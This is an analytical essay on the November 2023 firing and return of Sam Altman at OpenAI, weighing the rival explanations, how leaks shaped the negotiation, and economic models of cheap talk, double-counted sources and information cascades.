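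OpenAI has never published a written report of the review. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that many employees and executives had expected one. Altman told the magazine that the new board members had received oral briefings, which someone involved disputed. Taylor and Summers, who had chosen the firm, joined the board through the deal that brought Altman back. The summary is therefore more useful as evidence of what the old board had been thinking than as a judgment of Altman's conduct, since the former directors could contradict its account of their thinking.

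The last explanation to circulate was that a dangerous discovery had led to Altman's removal. On Wednesday 22 November, the day after OpenAI announced his return, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two unnamed people who said that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. It involved Q* (pronounced "Q star"), a model that could solve some grade-school math problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who supposedly wrote it did not respond to questions. The two sources also said the letter was one item on a longer list of grievances.

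The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the firing. A week later, two people familiar with the board's thinking also told The Messenger that the board had never received the letter, and added that it wasn't clear anyone had written one, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023). These denials are fairly credible because sources close to the directors rejected a story that would have helped them by casting them as the people who had tried to stop something dangerous.

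The project was real. Reuters reported in 2024 that OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry, and the company released a model based on it, o1, that September. Reuters' original article also ended by noting that Altman told a summit he had recently been in the room when researchers "push the veil of ignorance back," and that the board fired him a day later. Both events happened, and their order suggested a link, but the complaints against him were much older. The story can't have influenced the staff letter either, because it appeared two days afterward. By then employees knew who would run the company, but the public had just begun to ask an important new question, whether OpenAI had built something dangerous.

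One explanation was a dispute over safety or speed, which reporters were describing by Friday evening. In the usual version, Altman wanted to release products quickly and Sutskever wanted to slow down. On Monday, Fortune (2023) still listed the dispute as a possible cause, alongside Shear's denial. The WilmerHale summary supports Shear's denial.

However, several of the alleged deceptions concerned safety. Toner said in her 2024 interview that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. A release of GPT-4 in India was another warning sign for the directors, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Hagey reported that Microsoft had tested the model there without approval from the two companies' joint safety board, and that OpenAI's directors learned of this from an employee in a hallway.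 Hagey also reported that Altman told Murati the legal department had cleared another model, GPT-4 Turbo, to skip the safety review. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer said he had not told Altman that.

McCauley testified that the directors were worried about their oversight of the business because the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher." Her testimony is compatible with the WilmerHale summary. The directors apparently fired Altman because they thought they could not rely on what he told them, not because he wanted to move fast. Safety was one of the matters on which they most needed to rely on him.

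**The chip venture.** Bloomberg reported over the weekend that Altman had been seeking billions of dollars, partly from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds, for a company to make AI chips that would compete with Nvidia's. The plan was real, and he kept seeking money for chip manufacturing after his return. Sutskever and his allies reportedly objected that Altman was using OpenAI's name to raise the money. But the former directors did not name the venture among their main reasons in the 2024 interview or at trial. It may have added to their distrust, but no public evidence shows that it did more.

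Users of X suggested on Friday that hidden financial misconduct was behind the firing, partly because boards rarely fire a successful chief executive so abruptly for anything less. Lightcap denied it on Saturday, and the WilmerHale summary also ruled out financial concerns. No evidence of fraud has emerged since.

Altman had not told the directors about one financial matter, though. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, they were surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies. OpenAI's investors would not have shared in the fund's profits. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund, and in 2024 OpenAI transferred it out of his name. Toner objected that he had presented himself to the board as having no financial interest in the company. The fund is therefore better evidence for the charge that he lacked candor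 than for the charge of theft.

**An effective-altruist plot.** Scott's email shows that a version of this explanation had reached Microsoft's leadership by Sunday morning. The investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, soon publicly blamed the directors' belief in effective altruism. The explanation suited Altman's supporters because people who thought the directors were zealots could explain the firing without asking what Altman had done.

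Two of the directors did have ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, and McCauley had sat on the board of one of the movement's main organizations. The directors also approached Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival lab Anthropic, about a possible merger of the two companies. This looked suspicious because Anthropic has ties to effective altruists, but the directors approached him after the firing, and he turned them down.

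The main problem with the theory is that the firing needed four votes, and neither Sutskever nor D'Angelo was known as an effective altruist. Robertson and Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported Toner's testimony that the process began when Sutskever asked to talk and expressed serious concerns about Altman. Toner's and McCauley's beliefs may have made them more receptive to his complaints, which is roughly what Scott wrote, but that would not amount to a plot.

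The board's own explanation was **a pattern of dishonesty**, and the former directors have stuck to it. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes Toner's deposition, in which she cited Altman's lack of candor, his resistance to oversight, his "manipulation of board processes" and concerns that two of his senior managers had raised about his management. Fortune reported her saying there was "no one single cause." The New Yorker described about 70 pages of annotated messages, documents and photographs that Sutskever and others had compiled for the directors.

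The clearest incident began after Toner published a paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI's approach to safety. According to trial testimony, Altman then falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. The directors could check this by talking to each other. Murati testified that Altman did the same with executives, saying "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

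This kind of evidence is hard to pass on. A director who compares notes with a colleague and finds that Altman told them different things has a strong private signal. An employee who hears about it secondhand learns only that two people remember a conversation differently, and may reasonably blame a misunderstanding.

Altman blamed misunderstandings. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quoted his testimony that he was "an honest and trustworthy business person" and "was not trying to deceive the board." The witnesses against him were also less independent than one might assume from their number. Much of Sutskever's material came from Murati, and in his 2025 deposition he conceded that he had believed some of it without firsthand knowledge. The directors were therefore also relying partly on rumor, though less than the staff were, because the directors had documents and could question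 both executives.

It is now well established that the directors acted because they no longer trusted Altman, and their accounts of several incidents are credible. Whether his conduct justified removing him depends on how candid a chief executive must be with the board, and neither the trial nor the WilmerHale review settled that question.

| Explanation | First appearance | Who gained if people believed it | Where it stands |
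|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous discovery (Q*) | Reuters and The Information, 22 November | The directors, and OpenAI's reputation for research | False as a cause, on current evidence; the project was real |
| Safety or speed | Press reports, 17 November | The directors, among people worried about AI; Altman, among people who were not | Partly true: some alleged deceptions concerned safety |
| Chip venture | Bloomberg, 18–19 November | The directors | Unresolved: the plan was real, its role in the firing unclear |
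| Financial misconduct | Posts on X, 17 November | The directors | No evidence of fraud; partly true about undisclosed ownership of the fund |
| Effective-altruist plot | Scott's email, 19 November, and public comment within days | Altman and the investors | False as a plot; two directors had ties to the movement |
| Pattern of dishonesty | The board's announcement, 17 November | The directors | True as the board's reason; Altman denies intent, and whether it justified removal is unresolved |

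### How true and false stories spread online

Much of the speculation took place on X, formerly Twitter. The best-known study of true and false stories, *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, used the platform's data to trace about 126,000 chains of retweets between 2006 and 2017, involving some three million people. It included only stories that fact-checking organizations had rated. False stories were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts did not explain the difference. The false stories were more novel, and people's replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

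Many readers concluded that false stories spread differently from true ones, through longer chains of people rather than directly from one large account. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander tested this in 2021 with the same data. The false stories had produced larger chains, and large chains differ in shape from small ones regardless of content. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false chains of equal size, the differences in shape almost disappeared. False stories seemed to spread by the same process as true ones, but each person who saw them was more likely to pass them on.

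A small difference of that kind can have large effects. Suppose each person who shares a story causes an average of *m* others to share it, where *m* is below 1. One original post then leads to an average of 1/(1 − *m*) shares, including the first. If people are slightly more inclined to repeat the story, so that *m* is 0.9 instead of 0.8, the average number of shares doubles from 5 to 10.

The study by Vosoughi and his colleagues doesn't show that false explanations spread faster than the true one in November 2023. It covered claims that fact-checkers could settle, and nobody outside the boardroom could have settled why the directors acted. Most of the OpenAI stories also started from a real fact and made the doubtful claim that it had led to Altman's removal. Altman was raising money for chips, and OpenAI did have a project called Q*. Someone who checked either story would have found that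 the fact was true and might have concluded that the explanation was true as well.

*Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2016) traced rumors about breaking news on Twitter and found that users tended to support unverified claims whether or not they later proved true. True rumors were resolved sooner than false ones, presumably because it is easier to confirm that something happened than to show that it didn't. OpenAI's employees had three days before the staff letter, but most of the evidence that distinguishes between these explanations took months or years to come out.

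Lightcap's and Shear's denials did little to speed this up, because neither man offered a full explanation to replace the ones he rejected. The Institute for Public Relations' summary of *Effects of online rumors on attribution of crisis responsibility* recommends practical information over denial while the cause of a crisis is unknown. In *Source characteristics in denying rumors of organizational closure*, Bordia, Difonzo and Schulz found that a denial reduced belief in the rumor and anxiety more when people considered its source honest, while the source's knowledge and status made no overall difference. The directors knew the most about the firing, but by Sunday few employees were likely to believe them. Shear had no such history with the staff, but he had only just arrived and was repeating what the directors had told him.

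## Leaks as moves in the negotiation

Much of that weekend's news was about what would happen in the next few hours. Reporters wrote that Altman was about to return, the directors were about to resign and employees were about to quit. Readers could act on these stories and so make them more or less likely to come true. Repeating rumors about why the board had fired Altman could not make them true, because they concerned the past.

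Anyone who wanted Altman back had a reason to tell a reporter he was returning before it was true, because people's reactions to the report would help him. An engineer with an offer from Google would put off answering it if she preferred to work for Altman at OpenAI. An investor who had given up would see that pressure might still work, and call a director. A candidate for Altman's job would hesitate to accept a post that might last two days. A director who read that the board had agreed to resign would know what he had said himself, but might wonder what the other three had been telling Altman's side.

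Leaks can also backfire. The Verge's *OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO* (2023) relied on "a source close to Altman" for its claim that the board had missed a 5 p.m. Saturday deadline, by which many employees were set to resign. No mass resignation followed. *It's the endgame for Sam Altman's potential return to OpenAI* (2023) cited a source close to Altman who said on Sunday that Altman had set another 5 p.m. deadline. That deadline passed too. By Sunday evening, a director could reasonably have concluded that employees would not carry out the threat to resign.

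### How much an interested source can tell anyone

The standard theory of such claims is in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In their model, a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call the message cheap talk because it costs nothing to send and the receiver can't check it. Crawford and Sobel proved that the closer the two sides' interests are, the more information the message can carry.

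Suppose a source knows what share of OpenAI's staff will leave if Altman stays fired, while the directors initially consider every share from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. The directors want their concessions to match the true share. The source wants Altman back, so he would like them to act as if the share were 10 points higher. If they took his figures at face value, he would add 10 points. They would expect this and subtract 10, so he would add 20, and soon they couldn't rely on any exact figure he gave.

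The source can still credibly send a cruder message. If each side's losses grow with the square of the error, he can convey only whether the share is above or below 30 percent. On hearing "below," the directors act as if it were 15 percent, the middle of that range, and on hearing "above," as if it were 65. When the true share is exactly 30, the source wants them to act on 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so either message suits him equally well. He prefers to say "below" when the share is lower and "above" when it is higher, so he gains nothing by lying. If he wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the directors could learn nothing from what he said.

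The Verge's source also said that if Altman started a new company, the staff who had been ready to resign would "assuredly" go with him. On this theory, the directors should have discounted that claim heavily, since someone close to Altman would probably have made it whether 100 or 700 people were ready to leave.

Real leaks can be more or less reliable than the model predicts. A source who misleads a reporter may lose that reporter's trust, which gives him some reason to be accurate. But readers often can't tell how biased an anonymous source is. "A source close to Altman" gave them a hint, while "people familiar with the negotiations" could have been on either side. Also, in the model, talking about the facts doesn't change them, but a real report that hundreds of colleagues are leaving can persuade others to leave.

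### The reports beside the private messages

Exhibits from *Musk v. Altman* let us check some of these stories against what the participants told one another. Field describes the fullest set, the 78 texts between Altman and Murati. The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* gives the times of that outlet's headlines, and *Turmoil at OpenAI* (Heath and Davis) logged other outlets' reports as they came in. Fortune covered Sunday in two articles, *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023), which it republished from Bloomberg, and *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023).

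Field puts the exchange in which Murati called the situation "very bad" at around 2:30 a.m. on Monday. That can't be Pacific time, because Murati went on to tell Altman who would replace her, and the press had Shear's name before 9 p.m. on Sunday. If the exhibit uses Universal Time, the exchange was at about 6:30 p.m. on Sunday in San Francisco.

| Pacific time | What the press reported | What the messages show | Verdict |
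|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday afternoon | The Verge: the board is discussing Altman's return | At 7:42 a.m. Altman told Nadella he was on a board call | Accurate |
| Saturday afternoon | Bloomberg: Nadella has pledged to support whatever Altman does next | By 8:25 p.m. Microsoft had the papers for a new subsidiary ready | Accurate |
| Saturday, around 5 p.m. | The Verge: mass resignations may come soon | On Sunday Altman was still asking Murati whether to send the employees' letter | Early |
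| Sunday, 1:24 p.m. | Chang and colleagues: Bret Taylor will be on the new board | On Tuesday Altman said that only Summers was confirmed | Early |
| Sunday, shortly before 9 p.m. | Bloomberg: Murati is working to rehire Altman | Murati had told Altman that the directors wanted someone else in place that night | Right about Murati, out of date about the talks |
| Sunday, minutes later | The Information: Shear will be interim chief executive | Murati had told Altman it would be a "rando twitch guy" | Accurate |
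| Monday, 12:17 a.m. | The Information: Nadella says Altman and Brockman will join Microsoft | Early that morning Murati told Scott the board was close to resigning | Right about the announcement, but neither man joined |

Reporters were usually right about who was talking to whom and what each person wanted, but less often right about what would happen next, and most of their mistakes favored Altman.

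The Verge's claim that the board had agreed "in principle" to resign is harder to classify. Chang and colleagues repeated it on Sunday, adding that the directors had so far refused to resign officially, were vetting possible successors, and were deadlocked with Altman's side over who would sit on the next board. In the texts, Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree to "a configuration," and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it didn't work. The directors had probably said they would resign if they could accept their replacements. If so, the source described a real concession but left out its condition, which the two sides then failed to settle.

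On Sunday evening Altman was outside the directors' meeting and relied on Murati for news. He asked her whether things were going well or badly because Nadella "and others" were anxious. When he asked to join, she said the board didn't want him there. He offered to walk away if that would help. She said the directors wanted a new chief executive that night, and that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this."

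Altman also asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Murati replied that it wouldn't matter, because the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just didn't want Altman's "hand on agi." She was describing people she was fighting with, but her account fits their decision to appoint Shear despite two days of stories about Altman's imminent return.

The Bloomberg report that Murati was working to rehire Altman came out minutes before the news about Shear, Robison noted. The report was true but incomplete. In the texts, Altman asked Murati whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes. But if the 6:30 estimate is right, Altman and Murati had known for more than two hours that the plan was failing. The texts don't show whether Bloomberg's sources were unaware of this or hoped that publicity would rescue the plan by making the directors look as if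 they were overruling their own interim chief executive.

Forecasts in private messages could also be premature. Altman later said he had decided on Sunday evening to join Microsoft, in a post that Microsoft (2023) reproduced. Yet early on Monday, after Nadella had announced the move, Murati texted Scott that she and her colleagues were "close to having the board resign." Scott asked, "For real this time?" Murati thought so because Sutskever had signed the employees' petition. The directors held out until Tuesday night. Scott's question suggests that he had already heard similar forecasts from people much closer to the talks than any reporter.

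Later that morning Murati asked Nadella to make a public statement soon in support of the combined team. She said it was very important not to lose researchers to "Demis or Elon," meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who had founded the rival lab xAI that year. Although she asked for an open statement rather than a leak, her message is the clearest evidence in the exhibits that someone in the negotiation wanted to use publicity to influence what employees did. Field quotes no message in which Altman or Murati tells anyone to brief a reporter.

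### Altman's campaign and the board's silence

The New Yorker's April 2026 profile of Altman gives the fullest account of his efforts to win over the public. After the firing he returned to his house in San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile." The investor Ron Conway, the Airbnb co-founder Brian Chesky and the crisis-communications specialist Chris Lehane, who later joined OpenAI, advised him by phone and video. Lehane urged an aggressive social media campaign. Chesky kept in touch with the technology journalist Kara Swisher and passed on criticism of the board.

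The magazine also reported, citing one person with knowledge of the conversation, that Altman had let Murati know his allies were "going all out" and "finding bad things" to damage her reputation and those of others who had moved against him. Altman told the magazine he did not recall the exchange. He described a more relaxed household, saying he stopped work at six for cocktails and told people to calm down, but added that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day.

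The profile shows that Altman's advisers were working to shape coverage, but not that any of them was the "source close to Altman" in The Verge's stories. That source could have been an investor or a friend acting alone. The remark to Murati, if he made it, would have given her a strong reason to change sides, but the only source for it is one unnamed person, and she had other reasons.

Much of the campaign took place in public. On Friday night Brockman, whom the board had just removed as chairman, posted a timeline of the firing on X. The Information said the timeline gave the most complete details so far.

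On Saturday evening Altman posted that he loved the OpenAI team, and many employees reposted him with a heart. The hearts were ambiguous, and anonymous sources helped shape how they were read. Several told Alex Heath of The Verge that the hearts were meant to show the board who would leave with Altman. Heath's colleague Nilay Patel wrote that the hearts had led everyone to assume Altman was coming back. An employee who posted one may have intended only affection, but once Heath's sources had explained the hearts this way, the directors had reason to count each one as a possible resignation. Murati, the board's own interim chief executive, replied to Altman with a blue heart, as Oreskovic noted, and on the sources' reading she was threatening to quit.

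Much less is known about the directors' contacts with the press, and no comparable campaign by them has come to light. OpenAI's spokesperson did not answer The Verge's questions on Saturday, and the directors' main public defense that weekend was Sunday's memo to staff. People familiar with the directors' thinking anonymously denied the Q* story, but more than a week after Altman's return.

The imbalance limited what a careful reader could learn from the coverage, because when only one side briefs reporters, the number of stories that favor it mostly reflects how much briefing it does.

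### Counting one source three times

Suppose an employee thinks on Saturday that the odds of Altman's return are 1 to 4, a 20 percent chance. She then reads in three outlets that the board has agreed to bring him back. Suppose each report is twice as likely to appear if he really is returning as if he isn't. One such report should double her odds. If the three are independent, she should double them three times:

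1/4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2, or odds of 2 to 1.

That is a 67 percent chance. But if all three reporters spoke to the same person and did no further checking, the second and third reports tell her nothing new:

1/4 × 2 = 1/2, or odds of 1 to 2.

That is a 33 percent chance. If that one person would have told the same story whether or not it was true, even the first report is not evidence, and she should stay at 20 percent.

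The mistake matters because people act on these estimates. An engineer who would wait for Altman only if his return was more likely than not would wait at 67 percent and take another job at 33 percent. If several hundred people miscount the source in the same way and wait, OpenAI still has a staff for Altman to come back to, which makes his return more likely.

Readers can rarely tell how many sources a set of reports has. The Verge and Bloomberg both reported, without naming a source, that the board had agreed in principle to step down. They may have had different sources. But on Sunday evening several people on Altman's side, apparently including Nadella, were waiting for news that reached Altman through Murati. If three of them had each spoken to a different reporter, all three stories would have been based on Murati's impression of one meeting.

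Claims can also become firmer as reporters repeat them. On Sunday, Chang and colleagues called a Microsoft executive a "possible addition" to the new board and said it was unclear whether the company would take a seat. Oreskovic's digest of the day's news said Taylor was "slated" to join the board "along with someone from Microsoft." Bloomberg may have been more definite in an earlier version, but a reader who saw both articles could easily have taken the second as confirmation of the first. Tuesday's deal named three directors, none of them a Microsoft executive.

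*Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Unidimensional Opinions* (Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel, 2003) models people who listen to one another repeatedly and treat everything they hear as new, although much of it is their own earlier information repeated back to them. In this model, a person's influence depends on how much they know, how many people listen to them, and how many listen to those listeners. An adviser who can call a widely read reporter would therefore have far more influence than an equally well-informed engineer without that contact.

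In *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (2010), Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin studied people who state their opinions in turn. Each person has one piece of evidence, hears every earlier opinion, and wrongly assumes that each reflects only that speaker's own evidence. The second person combines the first person's evidence with her own. The third hears both, and so counts the first person's evidence twice. The fourth counts it four times and the fifth eight times. If that evidence should double the odds that a claim is true, the fifth person multiplies them by 2⁸, or 256. Eyster and Rabin showed that such a group can become almost certain of something false, even when its members together have plenty of good evidence.

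Experiments confirm that many people make this kind of error. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann asked participants to estimate an unknown number from several computer-generated reports. In one condition, some reports were averages that included a figure the participants had already seen. The participants knew this and had money at stake, but many still treated the reports as independent and so gave the repeated figure too much weight.

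In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil had participants read several articles that agreed with one another. Participants found the shared conclusion about as convincing when the articles all cited one original source as when each cited a different one. Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes (2022) later found that people did give independent sources more weight when the experimenters made the independence clear. That finding offers little help with anonymous leaks, because reporters who protect their sources can't say whether they share them.

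### When leaks are worth having

Employees and the public would have known much less that weekend without leaks, because the board told them nothing about the talks. They learned from reporters that Murati, Kwon and Lightcap wanted the directors to resign. This was true and important to anyone deciding whether to stay, and the directors would not have announced it. A person who leaks to gain an advantage can still be telling the truth, and reporters have few other ways to find out when an organization says little.

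Leaked documents deserve more trust than leaked descriptions. Cheap-talk theory covers claims that nobody can check, but readers can check the text of a memo. They could see what Lightcap had ruled out in his memo, but had no comparable text to examine for the description "agreed in principle."

The exit agreements that discouraged former employees from criticizing OpenAI are the best example from the company's own history. Kelsey Piper of Vox exposed the terms in May 2024. After Altman said he had not known about the clause on vested shares, Piper published company documents that gave OpenAI such powers over those shares, some of which bore his signature. OpenAI soon told former employees that it would release them from the promise not to criticize it. The company had shown no sign of disclosing the terms itself, so the public probably would not have learned of them without a leak.

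Documents can still mislead, because the leaker chooses which ones to hand over. A reporter can reduce this problem by asking for the rest of the thread, and by telling readers which side a source is on and whether another outlet's story relies on the same source. On the Saturday of the OpenAI crisis, employees would have learned more from one more sentence about the directors' conditions for resigning than from a second and third outlet repeating that they had agreed to resign.

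## Information cascades, in which people copy one another's judgment

By the end of Friday 17 November, three well-known people in American technology had publicly supported Altman. Brian Chesky of Airbnb and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had praised him, and the investor Ron Conway had called the board's decision irresponsible. An OpenAI engineer who read their posts might have reasoned that all three were unlikely to be wrong. The posts deserved less weight, though, if the men had followed one another instead of each judging the matter for himself.

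*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that sensible people can copy one another into a mistake even when together they have plenty of evidence against it. Abhijit Banerjee independently reached a similar result the same year.

### How two early choices can settle all the later ones

In the simplest version of the model, people decide one after another whether to accept or reject something. They want to be right, and they gain nothing by agreeing with one another. Each has a private signal that is correct with probability *p*. They can see earlier people's choices but not their signals.

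Suppose executives decide in turn whether to back a chief executive whose board has just fired him. At the start, he is equally likely to deserve their backing or not. Each executive's signal is right 70 percent of the time, so *p* = 0.7.

Ann goes first and has only her own signal, so she follows it. Suppose she backs him. Bob can infer that her signal was favorable. If Bob's signal is favorable too, he backs him. If it is unfavorable, the two signals cancel out, and he tosses a coin.

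Carol now sees two endorsements. If the man deserves backing, Ann's signal is favorable 70 percent of the time. Bob then joins her if his own signal is favorable (70 percent) or if it is unfavorable and the coin comes up for the man (15 percent). The chance of two endorsements is

0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595.

If the man doesn't deserve backing, a favorable signal comes up only 30 percent of the time, and the chance is

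0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195.

Two endorsements are therefore about three times as likely if he deserves them, so the odds that he does are 3.05 to 1. If Carol's own signal is unfavorable, she multiplies those odds by 3/7 and gets 1.31 to 1, a 57 percent chance that he deserves backing, so she should still back him.

Dan, who comes fourth, can work out that Carol would have backed the man whatever her signal was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was and backs the man too, as does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob had both rejected the man, everyone after them would have rejected him too. If they had disagreed, their choices would have cancelled out and Carol would have decided as though she were first.

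After two people, there is a 59.5 percent chance that a correct cascade has begun, a 19.5 percent chance that a wrong one has, and a 21 percent chance that the two have disagreed and the process starts again. After ten people, the chance that no cascade has begun is 0.21⁵, or about 4 in 10,000. The chance that the group ends up in the correct cascade is

p(p + 1) / 2(1 − p + p²) = 0.595 / 0.79 ≈ 0.75.

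Watching the others improves an executive's accuracy by only five percentage points over the 70 percent she would achieve alone. If eleven executives had instead written down their own signals and taken a majority vote, they would have been right about 92 percent of the time. The vote is more accurate because it uses all eleven signals, while most signals in a cascade are never shared.

An outsider who sees eleven executives in a row back the man, and treats these as eleven independent judgments, will put the odds in the man's favor at more than 11,000 to 1. But if the third and later executives were following a cascade, the odds are still 3 to 1, as they were after the second.

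The outcome also depends on who goes first. If two people with favorable signals choose before two with unfavorable ones, everyone backs the man, but in the reverse order everyone rejects him. Banerjee illustrated this with two neighboring restaurants. A hundred people initially think restaurant A is very slightly more likely to be the better one. Ninety-nine then receive a signal that favors B, but the one person whose signal favors A chooses first. The second person sees her go into A and infers that her signal favored it. Her signal cancels his own, so he falls back on the slight initial preference for A. He would have chosen A whatever his signal was, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and is in the same position he was, and all one hundred eat at A.

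*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021; final version 2024), cites Zhang's (2010) study of transplant queues, which found that patients turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them had done so. The queue closely resembles the cascade model, since each patient can see that others refused the organ but not why.

The same review cites an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which people could see which songs earlier participants had downloaded. The researchers ran the experiment with several separate groups, and a song's popularity in one group was only weakly related to its popularity in another.

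Expertise can make the group less accurate. If Ann's signal is right 71 percent of the time and everyone else's 70 percent, Bob should defer to her whenever they disagree, and so should everybody after him. The whole group then relies on Ann's signal and is right 71 percent of the time, less often than if her signal had been no better than the others'. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch called people like Ann "fashion leaders." The review notes that judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the junior judges from simply following the senior ones.

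### Why one public fact can break a cascade

The five-hundredth executive starts from the same odds that Carol worked out from the first two endorsements, 3.05 to 1. A public fact that counts against the man as strongly as one private signal would cut those odds to 1.31 to 1. The next executive's own signal could then decide the choice, so people would go back to using their own evidence. To reverse the cascade at once, a fact would have to be a little over seven times as likely to emerge if the man doesn't deserve backing as if he does. That would persuade even executives whose own signals favored him not to back him.

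This fragility distinguishes cascades from other kinds of conformity. When people conform because they fear punishment, or because being left alone would hurt them (as in a run), each new member makes the crowd harder to leave. Later members of a cascade don't add this pressure. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a New Mexico village where growers tried a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share who planted it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent two years later after the villagers decided it tasted worse.

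Even occasional public facts make a correct cascade more likely. When people's signals are right 75 percent of the time, the chance of being in the correct cascade after 1,000 people is 81 percent. It rises to 86 percent if an average of one independent, equally reliable fact becomes public along the way, and to 98 percent with ten.

Weak public information can do harm if it comes out before anyone has made a choice. People may rely on it instead of what they know themselves, so those who choose later learn less from their choices. A short, vague announcement at the start of a crisis can have this effect, while a detailed one contains enough information to be worth following.

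The argument that cascades are fragile assumes that people know how little evidence a cascade contains. The five-hundredth executive has to realize that nearly all the earlier endorsements were copies. Someone who makes the error that Eyster and Rabin described, treating every opinion as fresh evidence, will count the earlier endorsements as 499 independent judgments and dismiss a contrary fact as a fluke. A crowd of such people would be just as likely to be wrong but much harder to correct.

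### When cascades should not form

Cascades depend on people having only a few options. An executive who can only back or reject a leader may make the same choice whether her evidence is strong or weak. If she had to announce the probability that the leader deserved backing, say 57 percent, her answer would shift with her own evidence. The next person could then work out what she had learned, so the group would keep learning.

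In 2000 Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen identified a second condition, which concerns the strength of one person's evidence. In the example, nobody's signal is more than 70 percent accurate, so nobody can outweigh the first two choices. Smith and Sørensen considered groups in which, however many people have already chosen, there is some chance that the next person's evidence is strong enough to outweigh all their choices. Sooner or later such a person goes against a mistaken crowd. Those who come after realize that she must have had strong evidence, and the consensus changes, so the group gets the answer right in the long run.

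Even when people eventually learn the truth, it can take a very long time. In 2018, Wade Hann-Caruthers, Vadim Martynov and Omer Tamuz showed that when signals follow a bell curve, people who see only one another's actions learn far more slowly than people who see one another's evidence. Smith and Sørensen's result also requires well-informed people to act on what they know. Murati and Sutskever, the best-informed people on OpenAI's staff, signed the staff letter instead. Sutskever later testified that he had feared OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return.

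Economists now tend to treat the complete cascade as an extreme case. The review by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a milder and more general pattern, in which people act more and more alike and learn less and less from one another but never completely ignore their own evidence. In a five-day crisis, it would be hard to distinguish very slow learning from no learning.

### What people do in the laboratory

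Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran the first well-known test. The Noisy Channel (2010) reproduces a textbook's description of the set-up, in which an urn is equally likely to contain two red marbles and one blue or two blue and one red. Each participant in turn draws a marble, looks at it privately, puts it back, and announces which color they think is in the majority. A single draw matches the majority color two times in three. Anderson and Holt paid for correct guesses, so participants had a reason to use one another's announcements but none to conform for its own sake.

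If the first two participants say "red," a third who draws blue is more likely to be right by also saying "red." In most rounds where the early announcements favored one color in this way, participants formed the cascades the theory predicts.

Others soon questioned whether the participants had reasoned as the theory assumes. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested this experimentally and found little sign that people combined the evidence correctly. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their choices much better.

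The largest comparison supports Huck and Oechssler. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker 2010) pooled 13 experiments and estimated which choice would have earned the most in each situation. A rational player should abandon her own signal as soon as it is more likely to be wrong than right. The average player did so only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. An average player in Carol's position, where the odds were 1.31 to 1, would have kept her own signal and rejected the man. When players should have followed the others, they earned 53 percent of what was available, only slightly more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

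Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) showed in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* that Weizsäcker's test could find irrational behavior where there was none, because he had estimated the reliability of the signals from the data instead of using the value that the experimenters had set and told the players. The 2 to 1 figure may be somewhat off, but other evidence also supports the general finding. In a 2021 experiment by Marco Angrisani, Antonio Guarino and colleagues, participants stated their beliefs in turn, and overconfidence in their own signals explained the results better than a failure to notice that earlier opinions overlapped.

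That last result seems to conflict with the experiments described earlier in which people counted repeated information twice, but the settings differed. In the double-counting experiments, participants combined reports from other people or a computer. In the cascade experiments, they also had evidence of their own, which they seem to have preferred. People may therefore be too slow to follow a crowd if they have dealt with a chief executive for years, and too quick if they know him only from the news.

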